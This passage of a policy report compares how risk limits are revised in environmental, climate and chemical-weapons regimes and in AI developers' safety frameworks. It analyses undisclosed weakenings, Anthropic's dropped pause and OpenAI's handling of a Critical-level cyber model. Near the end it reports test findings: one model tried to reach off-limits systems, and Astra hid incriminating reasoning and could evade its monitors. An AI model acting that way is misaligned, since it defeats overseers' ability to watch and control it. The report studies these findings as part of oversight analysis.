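By then the data had not improved much either. Guerrero (2000) told senators in *Environmental Information* that the government was measuring human exposure to only about 6% of 1,456 potentially harmful chemicals. The Congressional Research Service (2002) describes a House bill that would have required a comparative risk assessment for every federal rule on health, safety or the environment, at a time when Congress was enacting no new requirements of this kind. Campaigners also used EPA's 1987 report to argue that all environmental protection should have to pass a cost-benefit test, although EPA had collected no cost data for the report.

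### Five reasons for concern about the climate

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews research for governments, faced a similar problem of comparison. Warming kills coral, floods cities and lowers harvests, and no common unit covers all of these. In 2001 the panel sorted the harms into five "Reasons for Concern":

- harm to unique and threatened systems, such as coral reefs
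- extreme weather
- the uneven distribution of harm between regions and groups
- total damage worldwide
- large-scale singular events, such as the loss of an ice sheet

Each group has its own vertical bar on a chart, with global temperature up the side. Colours show how severe the authors judge the risk to be at each temperature, from white for no detectable risk to red for high risk and, since 2014, purple for very high risk. The chart is nicknamed "burning embers" because of how the bars look. A line drawn across the chart at 2°C shows a separate judgement for each of the five groups, so the panel never has to decide how many damaged reefs are as bad as one flooded city. It can still relate every harm to one cause, rising temperature, which governments are trying to limit.

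The panel has moved the chart's colours down to lower temperatures over time. It placed high risk from large-scale singular events at around 4°C of warming in 2014 and at 2.5°C in 2018. Greenpeace's *After purple, will we be heading towards black?* lists some of the evidence behind the change, including signs that ice sheets had shrunk in an earlier warm period when the world was at most 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures. In the next full assessment, published in 2022, all five groups reached high or very high risk at lower temperatures than in 2014, according to the Met Office's *Reasons for concern*.

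A colour can move even without new evidence, because different authors write each report and set the levels by judgement. *Burning embers* (2020), a review of the method's history, called for more transparent and robust assessments. The bars also depend on how much people are assumed to adapt. IPCC (2025) notes that the charts comparing 2014 with 2022 assume little or no adaptation, so a country that built sea walls and changed its crops might not reach a given level of risk until a higher temperature.

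### Did the chart bring about the 1.5°C goal?

In 2010 governments agreed to keep warming below 2°C and to review whether the limit should be 1.5°C, as small island states had demanded. In the Paris Agreement of December 2015, they promised to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The IPCC's 2014 assessment came out in time to provide the scientific framework for Paris, according to Inside Climate News' *New IPCC Report Shows the ‘Climate Time Bomb Is Ticking’*, and its charts may have helped the island states make their case.

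The later downward shifts came in 2018 and 2022, too late to have caused the change. Governments also influenced the panel, which wrote its 2018 report on 1.5°C because they asked for it in Paris. The island states' argument was also partly about values. A chart can show that some countries face a grave risk at 2°C, but governments had to decide whether the rest of the world could accept that risk.

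### Limits for a whole planet

Planetary boundaries are closer to red lines because they set a limit for each danger. In 2009, a group of 28 scientists led by Johan Rockström identified nine processes that keep the Earth stable, according to *Humans have exceeded six of nine planetary boundaries*. For most of these processes, the scientists chose a measurable control variable and estimated a "zone of uncertainty" in which serious damage might begin. They placed the boundary at the safe end of the zone.

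For climate change, one control variable is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. In 2009 the scientists put the zone between 350 and 550 parts per million and the boundary at 350. In 2015 they narrowed the zone to between 350 and 450 but kept the boundary at 350. If they had placed the boundary in the middle of the zone, it would have dropped from 450 to 400. The same evidence can therefore change a limit or leave it alone, depending on the rule chosen beforehand for placing it.

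Richardson, Steffen and colleagues (2023), in *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries*, found that humanity had crossed six of the nine boundaries. Overshoot had grown for the boundaries that earlier reports listed as crossed. Ocean acidification was close to its boundary, and the ozone layer had recovered slightly. They also proposed a new measure of how well living systems function, based on how much of the world's plant growth people take or prevent, and found that this boundary had been crossed as well. The new measure may be better, but crossing a boundary on it doesn't show that conditions have worsened since the last report.

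Critics object that some of the boundaries are arbitrary. An ice sheet may have a point beyond which it can't recover, but the damage from clearing land or spreading nitrogen fertiliser mostly builds up gradually and differs from place to place, so there may be no global level at which it suddenly becomes dangerous. A global total also counts all fertiliser the same way, although extra fertiliser can pollute a lake in the Netherlands and help a family grow food on exhausted soil in Africa.

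The framework's defenders reply that a boundary marks where risk starts to rise, before any collapse, and that waiting for proof of a tipping point could mean waiting until it has passed. This is a fair answer to the charge of bad science, but in giving it they also concede that the number includes a judgement about how much risk is tolerable, and unelected scientists make that judgement. No treaty makes the boundaries binding and governments can ignore them, but this freedom from politics probably makes the limits easier to revise.

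### A chemical list that changed under a ban that did not

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans states from making or using any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not the treaty lists it. An annex sorts certain chemicals into three schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors may examine. The strictest rules apply to Schedule 1.

In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian double agent Sergei Skripal and his daughter with Novichok, a type of nerve agent that the Soviet Union had developed during the Cold War. Western governments blamed Russian intelligence. Novichoks were not on the schedules, and the revision went as follows:

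| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding them to Schedule 1 |
| 27 November 2019 | The treaty's member states approve this and a separate Russian proposal |
| 10 December 2019 | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) notifies all members |
| 7 June 2020 | The changes bind every member |

OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) gives the proposal's date, and OPCW (2020) explains the last two steps. The list is fairly easy to update, since a technical change of this kind takes effect for everyone 180 days after notification. Weakening the ban itself is far harder because it requires an amendment, which a single opposing vote can block and which the states that vote for it must then ratify.

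Even the easier procedure took 27 months from the attack. Russia first objected to the Western proposal but relented after making its own, and members adopted both by consensus, according to TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list*. Chemistry World reports that the two proposals added five families of compounds, the first additions since the treaty took effect. On the day they adopted the proposals, members failed to agree on the organisation's next budget, according to CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019). SIPRI's *Chemical and biological security threats* describes the organisation as under great stress that year from divisions among its members. States that distrusted one another could still agree on a narrow technical question, perhaps because Russia got something in return.

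Using Novichok as a weapon was illegal even before this change, which many headlines called a ban. Costanzi Research explains that the change placed the agents under the treaty's rules on declarations and verification. In August 2020, two months after the new schedules took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related nerve agent, and the OPCW found that this compound was still not listed. Using it as a weapon was nevertheless illegal, because the treaty's ban extends beyond the listed chemicals.

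The head of the OPCW told members that the update demonstrated the treaty's "adaptability", according to Business Recorder's *Watchdog bans UK attack poison in historic first*. A less generous reading is that members left a known class of weapon off the schedules for 22 years, until someone used it in an attack in Britain. A duty to declare chemicals also can't stop a government from hiding them.

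### What AI has and lacks

The cases differ in what people could measure, how often they repeated the work, and who had the power to act on it.

| Case | What people could measure | Repetition | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA ranking | Cancer risk, in part; most other harms only by judgement | One national ranking and one review | Congress, through laws and budgets |
| Reasons for Concern | Global temperature; the risk at each temperature is a judgement | Every major assessment since 2001 | The panel revises the levels; governments set the limit |
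| Planetary boundaries | A control variable for most processes | 2009, 2015 and 2023 | Scientists revise the boundaries; nobody has to obey them |
| Chemical schedules | Whether a substance belongs to a listed family | One revision in 22 years | The treaty's member states |

AI has many measurements, including test scores, computing power and counts of incidents. It lacks an equivalent of temperature in climate change, a single variable that drives most of the harms and that governments can aim to limit. Computing power comes nearest, but it is a poor guide to risk. Test scores are also less dependable than thermometer readings, because developers can train a model to pass the tests.

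Some assessments of AI risk are already repeated. The MIT team updates its repository twice a year, and the European Commission must review the EU's prohibitions annually. But the Delphi researchers have published only one ranking of the 24 risks, so nobody can tell whether expert opinion is changing. Repeating the survey with the same categories and severity levels would show this. If the researchers also wanted to correct the scale, they could ask some of the experts to use both versions, so that readers could distinguish changes in opinion from the effects of the new scale.

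Authority is the scarcest of the three. The EU can add a prohibition within its own borders. A bill was already under negotiation, and the ban starts about 11 months after the Grok scandal, less than half the time the chemical schedules took. No body can add a prohibition worldwide, and the institutions that might maintain a shared framework mostly produce advice. An AI office that ranked risks carefully but had no control over budgets or legal duties would probably have as little effect on spending as the EPA's staff did.

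The EPA's experience is the closest match to ranking AI risks, because its staff also had poor data, overlapping categories and no common unit. The climate comparison is weaker because carbon dioxide warms the air through a known physical process, whereas no single process connects biased hiring software with an engineered virus. AI risks may therefore not fit on one chart.

The chemical treaty offers a useful design for red lines. Legislators could fix a general prohibition, such as a ban on providing AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction, and let a technical body update the list of tests and dangerous tasks by a quicker procedure. But the treaty separates weapons from ordinary chemicals largely by purpose, which would not transfer easily to AI. A factory may make a toxic substance for pesticides but not for shells. A developer that releases a chatbot almost never intends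 to arm anyone, so a ban based on purpose would rarely apply. The general prohibition would have to cover harm that a developer could foresee and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, as the EU's ban on sexual deepfake generators does.

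## What happened when AI developers revised their own thresholds?

An AI company can rewrite its own limits as soon as its leaders agree, whereas the members of the chemical weapons treaty took 27 months to add Novichok to their schedules. Twelve developers have published safety frameworks, which set thresholds for their most advanced models, and seven have issued more than one version. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects 43 of these texts, going back to 2023. They are the best practical record so far of people changing limits on AI.

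### From a test result to a safeguard

A safety framework links each capability threshold to the safeguards that the company must have once a model reaches it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three capabilities: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then put strong safeguards in place before release. A model reaches Critical if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too, even if it never plans to release the model.

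OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice. These levels are thresholds rather than red lines because OpenAI can proceed once it is satisfied with its own safeguards.

### How much do the frameworks promise?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored all twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria for identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, so immature science does not fully explain the low scores.

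Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the amount of harm it is willing to accept. Deriving a threshold from harm starts with that tolerance, but most companies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A company that has never stated its tolerance can raise it without changing its framework.

Stelling and colleagues also found wording that leaves companies free to decide later. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, often without making clear who would make the final decision. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards.

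The scores measure how close each company comes to one group's ideal, since three of the six researchers had helped write the risk management framework behind the criteria. They also measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promised.

### Counting undisclosed changes

Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions of companies' frameworks, using an AI model for much of the first reading. For each of 710 commitments, he recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or added it, or moved it to another document. He counted a change as material if it affected what the commitment covered, when it applied, who had to act, how firm it was, what the company would publish, or what a test result would lead to.

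Zhu then read the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, and asked whether someone who read only that account would learn of each change. Microsoft, for example, had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, then changed this to at least every twelve. Its changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence". A reader would learn that the schedule had changed, but not that the discussions could become half as frequent, so Zhu classed the change as partly announced.

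Eight of the revisions came with an account. They contained 392 material changes:

| What the company's account told readers | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only that something about this commitment, or this type of commitment, had changed | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

The other four revisions were all by xAI, which published no account of them.

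Companies weakened, removed or moved elsewhere 75% of the existing commitments that they materially changed. They left 70% of these changes partly or wholly undisclosed, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

The 75% figure makes the revisions look more one-sided than they were. Zhu counts a removed commitment as a weakening but leaves the 173 new commitments out of the calculation. If they are included, weakenings make up about 48% of all material changes. The gap in disclosure comes almost entirely from vague descriptions. Companies omitted 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings entirely, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

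Several versions of Anthropic's Claude checked Zhu's classifications, but no other person did. After a second look at disputed cases, the share of changes that companies had not mentioned at all fell from 53% to 30%. The share they had not fully disclosed fell only from 67% to 64%, so it is the more dependable figure. Zhu draws no conclusion about motives, since the employees who write a changelog may simply describe the changes they care about most.

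These examples from Zhu's collection show how differently companies reported important changes:

| Company and year of revision | Earlier text | Later text | Company's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Threshold for automated research: progress speeds up substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Progress speeds up substantially compared with "historical rates" | It had "sharpened" its definitions |
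| OpenAI, 2025 | It will continue to enable outside research and government access | It may arrange outside evaluation when it sees a need | No mention |
| Meta, 2026 | It will not release a model at the High risk level | It may release one if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower | Stated plainly |
| xAI, 2026 | A model must be dishonest less than half the time on a named test | A general criterion for each risk, with no number | None published |

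California requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing a framework. Companies that sign the EU's code must provide a changelog explaining how and why they made each update. Neither rule requires a list of every changed commitment, and Zhu proposes adding that requirement. A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, would meet it. Anthropic's redline of one small revision showed all five material changes, two of which the company did not fully explain in its prose accounts. Redlines take almost no effort to produce, but readers still have to work out which edits matter.

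### Anthropic drops its unilateral pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the development of more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. Zhu found that the company had already softened this general promise in October 2024. Under the revised policy, if Anthropic couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Anthropic's account of the revision did not mention this change. The policy still included a narrower promise to pause training a model that needed stronger security until that security was ready.

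Anthropic replaced this with a conditional promise in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

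In the announcement, Anthropic said it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable in the current environment". It separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. There is a reasonable case for this. If Anthropic stops and its rivals continue, equally dangerous models will arrive anyway, perhaps from companies that take less care. A promise its leaders no longer expected to keep would also mislead governments that relied on it.

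The case against the change is that the new promise doesn't apply in a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners. If three companies are equally advanced and all adopt the rule, none has to stop, however dangerous their models become.

The loss of the pause was only one of 86 material changes in version 3.0. Anthropic weakened, removed or moved 56 commitments, strengthened four and added 26. It announced the loss of the pause, which was the most important change. But its account of the changes, at more than 14,000 words, omitted 27 of them, including the end of a commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

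By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, each time publishing a marked-up copy that showed the changes. The changelog for its separate document on legal compliance shows that Anthropic revised the threshold for automated AI research in June and July, but the company has withdrawn the earlier versions, so outsiders can't check what the threshold used to be.

### OpenAI reaches its Critical level

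OpenAI faced a different problem in August 2026, when a model approached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of a model that reached this threshold until it had specified safeguards and security standards for that level, but the framework itself did not specify them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on an internet forum, noted that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became that capable.

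OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of OpenAI's latest models. That pause was also a response to the Hugging Face break-in. The largest planned training run was still on hold, and OpenAI said it would revise the framework.

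OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August and confirmed on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model was at the Critical level. It began releasing the model two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI added safeguards for everyone else, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these could also interrupt legitimate work.

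The framework's text had apparently not changed by then. OpenAI's 1 September announcement still linked to the April 2025 version, and the collection Zhu assembled in September contains no later one. There was no public sign of a new version by late November either.

Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on what "specified" means. Its posts in August and September describe the safeguards it required, including isolated computers, monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions, and training to respect security limits. If those descriptions count as specifying a standard, OpenAI could resume development once it met that standard. But the framework has an appendix with examples of safeguards and security controls for the High level, and OpenAI published no equivalent for Critical, so outsiders had no written standard for checking its claim that the safeguards were sufficient.

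The word "halt" is also open to dispute. OpenAI stopped some work on Astra but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. It could argue that the requirement to halt applied only once it had confirmed the Critical level on 1 September. A stricter reader could reply that OpenAI should have stopped all development as soon as it could no longer rule that level out.

OpenAI did publish evidence for its decision. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach off-limits systems in 56% of runs when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. In a test of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests, while the earlier model refused 59%. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning and, when testers told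 it to, could sometimes evade the monitors OpenAI was relying on as a second line of defence.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described further changes. The company now uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. So OpenAI's practice became stricter while its framework apparently stayed the same. This is better than the reverse, but the company could abandon these practices without revising any document, and a study like Zhu's would not count the change.

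### When each model is compared with the last one

A company that compares each new model with its predecessor can let total risk creep up, and the same can happen across a whole industry. If companies measure marginal risk against every model already on the market, the baseline rises with each release. Suppose that attackers using the tools available in 2021 would kill 100 people a year, and that a developer may release a model if it raises expected deaths by no more than 10%. Three companies release models one after another:

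| Release | Expected deaths before | Expected deaths after | Increase over the previous level | Increase since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 100 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| Company B | 110 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| Company C | 121 | 133 | 10% | 33% |

Each company follows the rule, but a third more people die. If the rule had kept the 2021 baseline, it would have allowed A's model and stopped the other two.

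The argument for marginal risk is that it correctly measures what a single decision will change. Suppose one company carelessly publishes a model without safeguards, raising expected deaths from 100 to 150 a year. A second company has a well-guarded model that would add one more. Withholding it would keep expected deaths at 150 instead of 151, but users would lose any good it could do, such as helping hospitals repair their software. Under a fixed limit of 110 deaths, the second company would have to withhold its model because of the harm the first had caused.

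This is a good argument about one company's release, but it doesn't show that 150 deaths are acceptable. A government needs the total to decide whether to act against the rival or limit the whole industry. In the first example, Company C could truthfully say that withholding its model would prevent only 12 deaths, and Company B could truthfully say that withholding its own would prevent only 11. Only a rule that covers all three companies could prevent all 33.

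OpenAI uses both kinds of baseline. It defines the High level in biology by comparison with the tools available in 2021, so newer models don't raise the threshold. But a separate clause lets it reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the reduction publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

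Under these conditions, a race to the bottom could still happen, but only in public. If every company adopted the clause, each could reduce its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer, as long as it judged its own contribution to be small. OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it announced Astra's Critical rating and release.

Common limits would reduce the pressure to match a careless rival. РБК-Україна's news report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* says OpenAI has since called for leading developers to adopt shared capability thresholds and prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. One stated aim is to keep cautious companies from losing business to others. OpenAI also wants the limits reviewed regularly as safety methods improve, so outsiders would still need a way to judge each revision.

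### Telling learning from loosening

A company can have good reasons to relax a threshold. If careful trials showed that a model gave attackers no useful help, strict safeguards on it would burden users without protecting anyone. Four tests help distinguish a justified revision from one made for convenience.

| Test | Anthropic's version 3.0 | OpenAI's handling of Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company cite new evidence about the danger? | The reasons Zhu quotes concern competition and what one company can achieve | Yes, test results and the Hugging Face break-in |
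| Did it publish its reasons? | Yes, but it left 27 changes unmentioned | Yes, but without a full standard for the Critical level |
| Did it act before a model reached the threshold? | Yes, according to Anthropic, for its higher levels | No, it strengthened its safeguards after tests suggested that Astra might be Critical |
| Did outsiders review the decision? | Unclear, since Zhu did not study who approved the revision | Outside testers tried to break the safeguards, but OpenAI decided whether they were sufficient |

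On this evidence, Anthropic loosened its policy because it was no longer willing to stop alone, and it said so openly. This was a change in its value judgement, and it did not claim to have found that the danger was smaller. OpenAI tightened its practice in response to evidence, but it set its requirements late. By August it had a valuable model close to release, so it had a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards it could build in a few weeks were good enough.

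The timing of a revision is a weak check by itself. It guards against a company adjusting a rule to suit a particular model, but a company can also pass it by dropping a promise before the promise becomes hard to keep. A requirement for evidence about the danger is harder to get around, though a company that runs its own tests can choose which results to publish.

Outside review would help most with both problems, and general rules for revising red lines already include independent approval. The EU's AI Office could do part of this review without new powers. It receives each framework update from the code's signatories within five business days, so it could compare every new version with the previous one and ask the company to explain any weakened commitment.
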